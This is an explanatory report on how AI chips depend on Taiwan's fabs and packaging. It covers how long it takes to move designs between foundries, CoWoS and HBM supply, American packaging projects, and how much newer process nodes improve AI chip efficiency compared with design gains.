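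Qualcomm raised the speed of the main core from 3.0 to 3.2 gigahertz and said that the processor and graphics were each up to 10% faster. It also said that each used up to 30% less power, probably at equal speed, and that the whole chip used about 15% less. These are Qualcomm's own figures, and those given as "up to" are upper limits. Consistent with these claims, phone reviewers found that phones with the chip ran cooler and kept up their speed for longer.

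A 30% cut in power allows about 1.4 times as much work for the same energy (1 ÷ 0.7). Kevin Zhang also gives a figure of about 30% for a full generation at TSMC, so by this measure Samsung was about a generation behind on a process with the same name.

Some of the gain may have come from Qualcomm's engineers rather than the manufacturing process, because they had to lay out the whole chip again with TSMC's circuits and had several more months to find improvements. The result dates from 2022, and there has been no equally clean test since. Qualcomm has kept its top phone chips at TSMC, while Samsung has moved to a new kind of transistor at 3 nm and 2 nm. Qualcomm is reportedly in advanced talks about returning to Samsung, but Tom's Hardware says the yield problems could send the work back to TSMC.

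The gap between Samsung and TSMC can be small. In 2015 Apple bought its A9 phone chip from both companies, on Samsung's 14 nm and TSMC's 16 nm processes, and said that battery life differed by only 2% to 3% in normal use. The 2022 result covers only one pair of processes, so it shouldn't be applied to 2 nm without new measurements.

### Why moving a design takes years

Apple and Qualcomm could each use two foundries because they paid for two designs. A chip designer begins with code that describes what the circuit should do. This code can be used with any foundry, but almost every later design step depends on the foundry's manufacturing process.

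Each foundry supplies a process design kit, a package of software and data that includes the design rules for a manufacturing process. These rules state, for example, how wide a wire must be and how close it may run to the next one. Samsung, Intel and TSMC have different rules, so a layout that follows one foundry's rules will contain a huge number of violations under another's. The rules for a new process also keep changing. Intel finished version 0.5 of its 14A kit by July 2026 and planned version 0.9 for October. Designers can start with an early version, but they have to revise their work once the rules are final.

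The designer then needs new libraries of ready-made circuits. The simplest are standard cells, small groups of transistors that perform one logical operation, and software can swap these fairly easily. The circuits that connect the chip to HBM or to other chips are much harder to replace, because they handle very fast signals and their behaviour depends on the exact properties of the transistors. Specialist companies license many of these circuits to chip designers, but usually develop them first for TSMC because most of the buyers manufacture there. If a version for Samsung or Intel doesn't exist, someone has to design it and test it in silicon. Tan told investors in July that Intel was still building and checking its library for 14A.

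With the libraries in place, engineers arrange billions of transistors on the die again and check that every signal arrives on time. Lower density can force a design change at this point. A die that fills the maximum 850 square millimetres on TSMC's 2 nm process would need about 1,120 on Intel's 18A, based on TechInsights' density figures, so the designer would have to split it in two or remove about a quarter of the circuits. Rubin, which uses TSMC's 3 nm process, would probably fit within the limit on 18A.

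Designers send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the foundry takes several months to make masks and a first batch of chips. Designers often make small test chips beforehand to find problems in the difficult circuits, but the first full chip may still have faults, and each correction to the masks can add months. In qualification, which comes next, engineers run sample chips hot and at high voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), to check whether they will last. Customers test them in their own servers, and the foundry works to improve the yield.

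The total is roughly 28 months: a year for libraries and layout, five months for the first chips, another five for one correction, and six for qualification and early production. Tesla's schedule is similar. It signed with Samsung in July 2025 and expects AI6 in volume in late 2027, though AI6 is a new design and Taylor is a new fab. If Intel's unnamed customer was only starting its design in November 2026, the same schedule would end in March 2029.

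Tesla is also making an earlier chip, AI5, at both foundries. Musk said in July 2025 that the design was finished and that TSMC would make it. Tesla later added Samsung. According to an engineer quoted in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026), Samsung's version reached tape-out a year after Musk's statement. Musk has said the two versions will differ slightly in physical form but should run the same software.

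Time is a bigger obstacle than money for AI companies moving a chip design to another foundry. A common estimate for designing a 5 nm chip from scratch is about $540 million, and moving an existing design should cost less because much of the software and architecture carries over. Even $500 million would be only 1.25% of the revenue from a million GPUs at $40,000 each. Nvidia or Google could pay for a second design of every chip as insurance, but they would need to assign hundreds of scarce engineers to it for each generation. If they wait until TSMC's supply stops, they will probably have to wait about two years for new chips of their own design from another foundry, even if that foundry has spare capacity.

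## Packaging, memory and other steps between wafer and finished chip

A fab outside Taiwan can make good wafers and still depend on Taiwan to turn them into AI chips. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reported that TSMC's first Arizona fab was making Nvidia's Blackwell dies in volume and sending all of them to Taiwan for packaging.

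### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

The dies travel about 7,000 miles from Phoenix to Taiwan, where TSMC joins each pair to eight stacks of HBM, most of it from South Korea. The finished GPUs then go into servers, some of them at Foxconn's and Wistron's plants in Texas. Nvidia plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, but Tom's Hardware points out that this figure covers the full value of the systems, including GPUs packaged in Taiwan.

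Nellis, Cherney and Lee (2026), in *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*, wrote more cautiously that "many" Arizona chips must go back to Taiwan. Some phone chips may be sent elsewhere. The difference hardly matters for Blackwell, which needs CoWoS packaging, because all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan.

The round trip to Taiwan for packaging almost certainly continues in December 2026. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year, according to GeekRadar. Amkor, the American company that will package chips for TSMC nearby, hasn't finished its plant either. If Taiwan stopped work, Phoenix could keep making Blackwell dies but would have to store them. Dies keep for years in dry storage, but AI companies would get no finished chips from them until a suitable packaging plant opened elsewhere.

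### What CoWoS does

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate," which is the order of assembly. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers and bonds the computing dies and HBM to it with tiny solder bumps. It then cuts the wafer into assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate, a stiff board that spreads the fine connections out to the coarser spacing of a circuit board.

HBM needs an interposer because it has so many wires. Each stack in a Blackwell GPU has 1,024 data connections along an edge about 11 millimetres wide. Fitting them in one layer would require a wire roughly every 11 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), not counting wires for power and control. Wires are about 20 micrometres apart in an ordinary substrate but can be 1 or 2 micrometres apart on silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives this difference in density as the reason conventional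 packaging can't replace CoWoS.

Most packaging plants also lack the machines to make interposers, which requires lithography and etching as in a simple fab. Even with the machines, a new entrant would have to learn to join many expensive parts without spoiling any of them. If each part has the same independent chance of being joined correctly, then

yield of package = (chance of success per part)^(number of parts)

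A Blackwell GPU combines two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each of these ten parts has a 99% yield, about 90% of packages work, but at 97% only 74% do. A failed package usually wastes everything in it, and by the end of 2025 HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips. A designer therefore has good reason to wait for a proven packaging line, even when a new one has spare capacity.

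### How much of the world's supply AI chips use

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The table also shows where the components come from, excluding China.

| Component | Share used by the four designers | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in the 3 nm and 5 nm classes | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 | Taiwan |
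| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% after TSMC's expansion in 2025 | Taiwan |
| HBM | nearly all in the second half of 2025 | South Korea |

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the world's fabs made about 3.8 million of these wafers in 2025, so the four designers' 11% share was around 420,000, or 35,000 a month. The designers also used roughly 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month, out of an average capacity of about 54,000. AI chips took about 1.3 packaging wafers for every wafer of computing dies because an interposer has to be large enough to hold the memory as well.

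If AI companies lost access to Taiwan's fabs, they could outbid phone and computer makers for wafers from other countries. They couldn't do the same for packaging or memory, because they already use most of the supply. Their share of wafers has probably risen since 2025 as chips like Rubin moved to 3 nm, so they may have less room to outbid others now.

Packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when TSMC's expansion eased it and HBM became scarcer. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. But packaging is tight again. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth."

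TSMC has nevertheless added packaging capacity much faster than a company can usually add wafer capacity. Its CoWoS lines could handle about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. Industry estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000. This suggests that packaging would be quicker to rebuild than wafer production after a loss of Taiwan. However, TSMC had experienced staff and existing suppliers, and an emergency programme elsewhere might have neither.

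### The American packaging projects

Three projects are meant to bring the missing steps to the United States.

| Project | Work | Cost | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | packaging and testing | $7 billion in two phases | early 2028 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | CoWoS and stacked dies | part of TSMC's $265 billion | before 2029 |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | $3.87 billion | second half of 2028 |

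None of the public plans gives a capacity in wafers or chips. The closest is Amkor's figure of up to 750,000 square feet of cleanroom, which is hard to convert into a number of chips without knowing what the lines will do.

Amkor's plant is the furthest along. The company broke ground in October 2025 and expects to complete the first building in mid-2027, with Apple and Nvidia as its lead customers. In April 2026, TSMC's Kevin Zhang told Nellis and colleagues that the companies were still discussing which technologies Amkor could offer. In June, TSMC agreed to buy packaging and testing from Amkor for ten years. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) describes the deal as a joint expansion of advanced packaging in Arizona. Some of the plant's capacity will go to Apple, whose phone chips don't need CoWoS.

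TSMC's own plans for Arizona begin with two packaging plants. According to DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*, the first will stack dies and do the "chip on wafer" part of CoWoS. TSMC could leave mounting on substrates to Amkor. The second plant will use CoPoS, a newer method that replaces round interposer wafers with rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. TSMC's December announcement gave no dates or products for either plant, so these details may have changed.

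These plants will supplement a Taiwanese industry that is also growing. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, describe how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

### Intel's alternative

Intel can already do advanced packaging outside Taiwan. It was the first large chipmaker to use such methods, between 2017 and 2019, according to *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* (Shilov, 2026). Its two main technologies are Foveros and EMIB. Foveros stacks dies vertically, and Intel runs it at scale in New Mexico, mostly for its own products. EMIB is the closer substitute for CoWoS. It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies, or a die and a memory stack, meet. The bridges provide dense wiring at those points without a large interposer underneath.

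The version for large AI chips, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, as well as capacitors that help steady the power supply. In December 2026 Intel said it had started making the first batches of a package about 120 millimetres square and had validated HBM from all three major suppliers for packages of this class, according to GeekRadar's *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel Foundry* (2026) says that the package will have 20 bridges, that Intel plans to increase production in 2027, and that a packaging complex in Penang, Malaysia, is 99% built.

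Google would be the most important customer. It has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS for its next TPU, code-named Humufish (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*), and booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). Google hasn't confirmed the order. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit to EMIB publicly, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026).

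Wei told investors in July that he welcomed Intel's EMIB-T packaging because it would relieve TSMC's packaging lines and help TSMC sell more wafers. But if TSMC makes the TPU dies in Taiwan, a war there would still stop production, even if Intel packages them in New Mexico or Malaysia.

It is also unclear how well Intel can package very large chips in volume. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages of five reticles (five times the maximum size of a single die) and that he thought no other company could do this. Intel's new package is for nine reticles, larger than anything TSMC has in volume production, but a first batch provides little evidence about yield.

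### Where the memory comes from

Memory is much less dependent on Taiwan. SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, while Micron makes its in Taiwan and Japan. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in its fiscal quarter to August 2025. Epoch AI puts the world HBM market at $7.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $9.5 billion in the third, so Micron's share was between a fifth and a quarter, and at least three-quarters of HBM by value came from South Korea.

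The newest memory again depends partly on Taiwan. Every HBM stack sits on a base die, which controls the memory above it. SK hynix said in 2024 that it would use a TSMC process for the base die of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Samsung makes its own base dies. If TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stopped, SK hynix might have to fall back on HBM3E, the older memory in Blackwell, once its stock of base dies ran out.

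SK hynix's plant in Indiana would make little difference if Taiwan were lost, because it will package memory that already comes from outside Taiwan. Its main benefit is to bring another production step to the United States. HBM might even be plentiful in the first months after a loss, because the packaging lines that normally use it would have stopped.

### Substrates, masks, chemicals and engineers

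How much other fabs depend on Taiwan for materials and expertise is harder to establish, but substrates are one of the clearer cases. AI chips use ABF substrates, named after the insulating film between their copper layers. Tom's Hardware reports that production of these substrates is concentrated in Japan and Taiwan. Losing Taiwan's supply would cause a shortage, but Japanese suppliers such as Ibiden could continue production, and AI companies could outbid PC makers for their output.

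TSMC makes many of its own masks and groups mask making with packaging and testing in its 2026 capital budget. Its summary of its Arizona plans lists fabs, packaging plants and a research centre but no mask shop, though one could be inside a fab. If Arizona gets its masks from Taiwan, losing that supply would hurt new chips first, because a fab that already has the masks for a chip can keep making it until the masks wear out or need correction.

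The most critical suppliers of chemicals and spare parts are mostly outside Taiwan. ASML makes its lithography machines in the Netherlands, and Japanese companies dominate the light-sensitive films used with them. TSMC's Arizona site buys from many of the same companies as its Taiwanese fabs. Some analysts claim that even Samsung and Intel couldn't make chips without Taiwanese inputs and would need years to replace them. This may be true of some parts or materials, but it is unproven until someone identifies them and shows that nobody else can supply them.

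The evidence for dependence on TSMC's engineers is stronger. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough workers skilled enough to install the machines, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan, and Wei says a process such as A14 takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production. Without its engineers there, Arizona would probably be stuck with the processes it already had.

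Whether it could keep even those running is less certain. The first Arizona fab has been in production for two years, reportedly with yields like those in Taiwan, so its staff can handle routine work. But they have always been able to ask colleagues in Taiwan about faults they couldn't explain.

### The first AI chips made without Taiwan

A few AI chips may already be made without Taiwan. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, and the Groq inference chip that Samsung reportedly makes for Nvidia needs no HBM, so it doesn't require the hardest kind of packaging.

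A leading GPU or TPU with HBM could be made outside Taiwan in 2027 at the earliest. A company could combine dies from Arizona with Korean memory and a Japanese substrate, and have Intel package them using EMIB-T, but no company has announced such a chip. Nvidia would have to redesign Blackwell's package, and Intel wasn't on Nvidia's list of manufacturing partners in July.

Early 2028 is more realistic because Amkor plans to start production in Arizona then. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks between packaging and sale, so the first chips could reach customers that spring if Amkor keeps to its schedule and its first lines can substitute for CoWoS.

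The volume would be small at first. If Arizona used 5,000 wafers a month for Blackwell, it could supply dies for about 840,000 GPUs a year. At 1.3 packaging wafers per wafer of dies, Amkor would need capacity for about 6,500 packaging wafers a month, or 6% to 7% of what TSMC should have in Taiwan by the end of 2026. New lines take time to reach full output, so a reasonable guess for 2028 is a few hundred thousand GPUs.

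Google's order could raise the total to several million, but only if the TPU dies also came from outside Taiwan. If each TPU had two dies of the largest size and a wafer yielded 29 working dies, making 3 million TPUs a year would take about 17,000 wafers a month. That would be a large part of the output of Arizona's second fab, which will also have other customers. The fab is not due to start 3 nm production until the third quarter of 2027. Production of millions of AI chips a year without Taiwan is therefore more likely from 2029 than in 2028. Tom's Hardware expects the first chips with wafer production, packaging and HBM packaging all done in the US in 2028 or 2029.

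## How much speed and efficiency a newer process gives

Packaging and memory limit how many AI chips a country can finish, while the manufacturing process limits how much each chip can do. By TSMC's own figures, an AI chip made on its 7 nm process can do about a third as much arithmetic as a 2 nm chip using the same amount of electricity. The gap is often narrower in practice because a newer process does little to improve memory. Better chip design has also produced much larger gains than better manufacturing has.

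### TSMC's published gains

For each new process, TSMC publishes how much faster a circuit runs at the same power, how much less power it uses at the same speed, and how many more transistors fit into the same area of logic (the circuits that do arithmetic and control).

| Step | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm | up to 30% higher | 55% lower | 3 times |
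| 7 nm to 5 nm | 15% higher | 30% lower | 1.84 times |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | about 1.6 times |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.2 times |
| 2 nm to A16 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to 1.1 times (whole chip) |
| 2 nm to A14 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2 times |

The 5 nm figures come from a 2019 paper by TSMC engineers. The 3 nm figures are for N3E, which TSMC calls its optimized 3 nm process. The 2 nm figures are for N2P, the version TSMC expects most 2 nm customers to choose. Neither A16 nor A14 is in volume production yet. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 has slipped to 2027, and TSMC plans A14 for 2028.

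Multiplying the three steps from 7 nm to 2 nm gives:

speed at equal power = 1.15 × 1.20 × 1.18 ≈ 1.6

power at equal speed = 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.64 ≈ 0.31

logic density = 1.84 × 1.6 × 1.2 ≈ 3.5

A 2 nm circuit can run about 1.6 times as fast as a 7 nm circuit on the same power, or equally fast on 31% of the power. TSMC's A14 process should need about a quarter of the power of 7 nm. TSMC compares A14 with N2, the original 2 nm process, which it says uses 30% less power than 3 nm. The estimate is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24.

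Density gains have shrunk from 3 times to about 1.2 times per generation, but power savings have stayed at 30% or more. A fab that doesn't move to the next generation now falls behind mainly in energy efficiency. It can still improve the process it has. TSMC's N4P, a refined 5 nm process, is 11% faster than the original, and TSMC (2026) has announced a 2 nm variant that uses 8–10% less power than N2P.

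These figures all come from TSMC, which sells the processes, and probably describe favourable cases. TSMC measured the 15% speed gain of 5 nm on the Arm Cortex-A72, a small general-purpose processor core that has little in common with an AI chip. The figures also don't cover other companies' processes, which can be a generation worse than TSMC's process of the same name, as Qualcomm's move from Samsung to TSMC showed.

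### Why AI designers take the power saving

Transistors on a newer process switch faster at a given voltage. An engineer can keep the voltage and raise the clock speed, or keep the clock speed and save power by lowering the voltage until the circuit is just fast enough. A design can also combine some of each gain, but it can't have both in full.

Phone and laptop makers often want the speed, because many programs on these devices consist of steps that must run one after another. AI work is mostly matrix multiplication, in which millions of multiplications can happen at once, so a designer can add more arithmetic units instead of making each one faster. Adding units also uses less energy than raising the clock speed, which usually requires a higher voltage.

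Suppose a 7 nm AI die is full of arithmetic units and already produces as much heat as its cooling can remove. At the same clock speed on 2 nm, each unit uses 31% of the power, so the designer can run 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2, times as many units. The 3.5-fold density gain leaves just enough room for them. The resulting performance gain is twice the 1.6-fold gain from a faster clock alone.

The same calculation for each process gives a first answer to how much slower older chips are.

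| TSMC process | Power needed for the same work (2 nm = 1) | Work done on the same power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 nm | 1.6 | 64% |
| 5 nm | 2.2 | 45% |
| 7 nm | 3.2 | 31% |
| 16 nm | 7.1 | 14% |

Against the 3 nm process that TSMC uses for Rubin, a 7 nm chip would do about half as much work per watt.

### What a newer process doesn't improve

TSMC's percentages apply to logic, but an AI chip also contains a lot of other circuitry, including SRAM, the fast memory that holds data next to the arithmetic units. *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an SRAM cell on TSMC's first 3 nm process was only about 5% smaller than on 5 nm. The analog circuits that send signals to other chips also shrink slowly.

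TSMC's estimates for whole chips assume a die that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*. Logic is 1.6 times as dense at 3 nm as at 5 nm. If only the logic shrank, the die would take up 81% of its old area (0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.5) and be 1.23 times as dense. TSMC's own figure for the whole chip is 1.3 times, well below the gain for logic alone.

The parts of a chip that do not improve also limit the power savings. Suppose that 40% of a chip's power goes to memory and to links with other chips, and that this part does not improve. Moving the rest from 7 nm to 2 nm would cut total power to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.31, or 59% of its original level. Work per watt would be 1.7 times as high, instead of 3.2 times.

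Waiting for memory can reduce the benefit further. *Defying Moore*, a modelling study in *Communications of the ACM*, divides a program's running time into three shares: arithmetic (c), moving data to and from memory (b), and other delays (d). It then calculates

speed-up = 1 ÷ (b ÷ s_b + c ÷ s_c + d ÷ s_d)

where each s is the factor by which the new process speeds up that share. The study holds memory bandwidth constant, so s_b is 1. From 12 nm to 3 nm, arithmetic could become 14.5 times as fast, from 6.7 times the density and 2.2 times the clock speed. But if memory takes 26% of the time, arithmetic 64% and delays 10%, the whole program becomes only about 2.9 times as fast. For language models the study puts the gain from 7 nm to 3 nm at just 1.45 times.

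The model did reasonably well when the researchers tested it on two Nvidia GPUs. It predicted that the 7 nm A100 would run BERT, an early language model, 2.3 times as fast as the 12 nm V100, and they measured 2.1 times. It did worse on a recommendation program that spent most of its time on delays, where it predicted 1.8 times and they measured 1.2.

The model's weak point here is that it holds memory bandwidth constant. Nvidia usually adopts faster memory along with a new process, so memory limits its new chips less than the model implies. The faster memory is not strictly a benefit of the process, though, since a designer on an older process could also use faster HBM if the chip's interface supported it and someone would sell it.

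Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm can therefore multiply performance by 1.45 for a job that often waits for memory, or by about 2 for a chip limited by power. If power and memory were both unlimited, TSMC's density and speed gains would combine to multiply performance by about 4. The factor of 2 is the most useful for large data centres, because their owners most often run short of power.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

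Nvidia's GPUs have improved far more than any of these process figures would imply. In his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally broke down a thousandfold rise in peak performance over about ten years, from the K20X to the H100. He extended the comparison to Blackwell in a Singapore lecture published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X's generation to Blackwell |
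|---|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16 times | 32 times |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 times | about 13 times (implied by the total) |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | about 5,000 times |

Using numbers with fewer bits helped most. A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits in each cuts the energy to roughly a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs went from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and finally 4.

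Complex instructions reduce the energy a chip uses on overhead for each calculation. Dally estimates that fetching an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by one multiplication and addition. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that performs 128 operations on small matrices at once, which cut the overhead to 22% of the energy used for the calculation itself. It has since fallen to about 11%. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, but it only helps if developers have arranged a model's zeros in the right pattern.

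Moving from a 28 nm to a 4 nm process contributed a threefold gain in performance per watt, by Dally's measure. He said the process names would lead one to expect a factor of about 7, but that they are "a little bit made up." The spacing of the metal wires, which he considers more meaningful, shrank by a factor of slightly less than 3.

Dally's figure of 2.5 times for the step from 28 nm to 5 nm is surprisingly low next to TSMC's. The power savings TSMC publishes for the shorter step from 16 nm to 5 nm multiply to 1 ÷ (0.45 × 0.70), or 3.2 times. TSMC's customer evidently gained less from new processes than TSMC's percentages imply. Spread evenly over three generations, 2.5 times is about 1.36 times per generation. At that rate, the three generations from 7 nm to 2 nm would also give 2.5 times, so the real gap for an AI chip limited by power is probably closer to 2.5 than 3.2.

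Dally's accounting may give the process too little credit in another way, because smaller transistors made room for the new matrix circuits. Nvidia's V100 had 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres in a 12 nm process, and the H100 had 80 billion on 814. His breakdown also omits power use, although the K20X drew 235 watts and the H100 draws up to 700. Performance per watt rose by about 340 times, so some of the thousandfold gain came from using more power.

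### Hopper to Blackwell, and then Rubin

Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell shows what designers can do without a new process. TSMC makes both on 4 nm-class processes. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia kept Blackwell on 4 nm because it was unable to use TSMC's 3 nm process. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) reports that Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as Hopper, on about twice the silicon area.

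In 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100. Nearly all of that gain comes from having two dies, since each die is only about 15% faster than the H100's. The gain is larger for a user who moves from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. In each clock cycle, a B200 processing block performs four times as many 4-bit operations as an H100 block does 8-bit operations, which makes the B200 about 4.6 times as fast overall. If the B200 draws 1,000 watts and the H100 700, the B200's work per watt is 1.6 times as high in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.2 times as high with the move from 8 bits to 4.

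That second figure equals TSMC's entire gain from 7 nm to 2 nm, and it came from a change in number format. Nvidia's tests suggest that the change can have little effect on accuracy. A language model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with both 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. But these are the seller's own results on one exam, and they cover only inference. Training at 4 bits is harder because small rounding errors can build up over many steps.

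The process helped a little. Blackwell uses a refined version of Hopper's process, and Tirumala and Wong's figures imply up to 30% more transistors per square millimetre. Huang's estimate that transistors improved by 75% from Hopper to Blackwell is hard to reconcile with either of these.

Nvidia also projected that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs would run a very large language model with 30 times the throughput per GPU of the H100 and 25 times the energy efficiency. It assumed 4-bit numbers for Blackwell and required each token to be generated within 50 milliseconds, a limit that greatly reduces the throughput of GPUs with slow connections. Most of the difference between 4.6 times and 30 times therefore comes from the links between chips rather than the chips themselves.

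Rubin combines a better design with a newer process. According to the website siliconeposh, it has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell, which matches TSMC's density gain from 5 nm to 3 nm. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for training, about 3.5 times Blackwell's roughly 10 quadrillion without sparsity. The newer process could account for a factor of up to about 1.9, with 1.6 from density and up to 1.2 from speed. The remaining factor of about 1.8 would have to come from design and Rubin's higher power consumption.

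### Fast inference from a 14 nm fab

Groq's first chip is the best-known example of an AI chip made on an old process that beat newer chips in one respect. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made it on a 14 nm process in Malta, New York. The chip keeps a model's weights in 230 megabytes of SRAM on the die and has no HBM. Its arithmetic units can read the SRAM at about 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100 can read its HBM. This suits the decode stage of inference, where memory speed matters most.

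In late 2023, Groq said it was running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at around 300 tokens per second for each user. GPU services were several times slower. Groq's chip also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor CoWoS packaging, two of the scarcest inputs to other AI chips.

Groq's approach takes a lot of silicon. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that fits on two H100s fill more than 300 Groq chips, and Groq reportedly used 576. Each die is about 725 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 73 whole dies, of which about 35 would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A single installation would therefore use up about 16 wafers. If each chip drew 200 watts, the installation would need 115 kilowatts, as much as 115 GPUs drawing 1,000 watts each. Groq could share the installation among many users at once, but a model with a trillion parameters would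 need over 4,300 chips just for its weights.

Training on chips like Groq's looks impractical. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 4,900 chips to store all this, not counting intermediate results. Even the newer Groq chip that Samsung reportedly makes for Nvidia has only about twice as much memory. Groq's approach can therefore provide fast inference for small and medium-sized models in an emergency, but it cannot replace the GPU.

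*Defying Moore* makes a more ambitious case for old processes by simulating Galileo, a 12 nm chip specialized for AI, and comparing it with Nvidia's GPUs. One version, with a die of only 498 square millimetres, matched the peak performance of the 7 nm A100. It was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training because it kept its arithmetic units busier. A version near the maximum die size averaged 1.4 times the H100's speed in inference and 1.1 times in training, and it used at most about a third of the energy.

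Nobody has built Galileo, and simulations tend to miss problems that engineers find in real chips. The large version had 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and it performed worse than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to a modern language model. The tests also covered only single chips, while frontier training depends on thousands working together. Still, the results make it plausible that a specialized design could make up for being one or two process generations behind a general-purpose GPU.

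### Why good design doesn't close the gap

The obvious reply is that designers at the leading edge can use the same ideas. To a first approximation,

work per watt = gain from process × gain from design

A better design closes the gap only until the leader copies it. If a company on 7 nm adopts 4-bit numbers, its chips improve by the same factor as Nvidia's did, so the gap stays the same. Galileo's methods would presumably also work on 3 nm, where the chip would have room for several times as many units.

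Dally's figures give a rough estimate of the gap in years. A gain of 5,000 times in 12 years is a doubling every year. Excluding the factor of 3 from process improvements, the gain is still about 1.86 times a year. At that pace, other improvements would make up a gap of 3.2 times in about 1.9 years. A designer confined to 7 nm would therefore be about two years behind an equally good designer on 2 nm, a serious but not prohibitive handicap.

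Making up the same process gap through better design could take longer in future, because some of the best design gains are nearly used up. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% of energy use, so removing it entirely would save no more than that. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and a 2-bit number can take only four values.

Dally sees other ways to save energy, such as using more efficient number formats and keeping data closer to the arithmetic units. In an example from his 2023 slides, fetching a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip uses 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory on the die. Customers of older fabs could pursue these savings too.

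Designing a new GPU for an older process would take a lot of engineers. Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Nvidia can spread that work over millions of chips, but it has little reason to assign the same people to an old process while new ones are available. This supports Huang's claim that returning to 7 nm would make sense only if the world had no prospect of more advanced capacity.

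### What an older process costs

The best-known estimate of the economic penalty of using older processes comes from *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (Khan and Mann, 2020), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper compares the cost of making and running chips that provide the same amount of AI computing but are made on different processes. Its model includes the cost of silicon, design, packaging, testing and the electricity the chip would use each year.

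The comparison uses a chip with as many transistors as a 5 nm die of about 600 square millimetres. The same transistors take up more silicon on an older process, so a wafer held about 71 of these chips at 5 nm but only 12 at 16 nm. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives the resulting prices for 2020.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
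| Price for the same number of transistors | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer cost over four times as much as a 16 nm wafer, but the silicon for each chip was only 28% cheaper, and slightly more expensive than on 7 nm. Most of the advantage of a new process therefore had to come from using less electricity. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, concluded that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over a three-year life. Buteau, in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, cites an estimate that the newest process is about 33 times as cost-effective as a trailing one.

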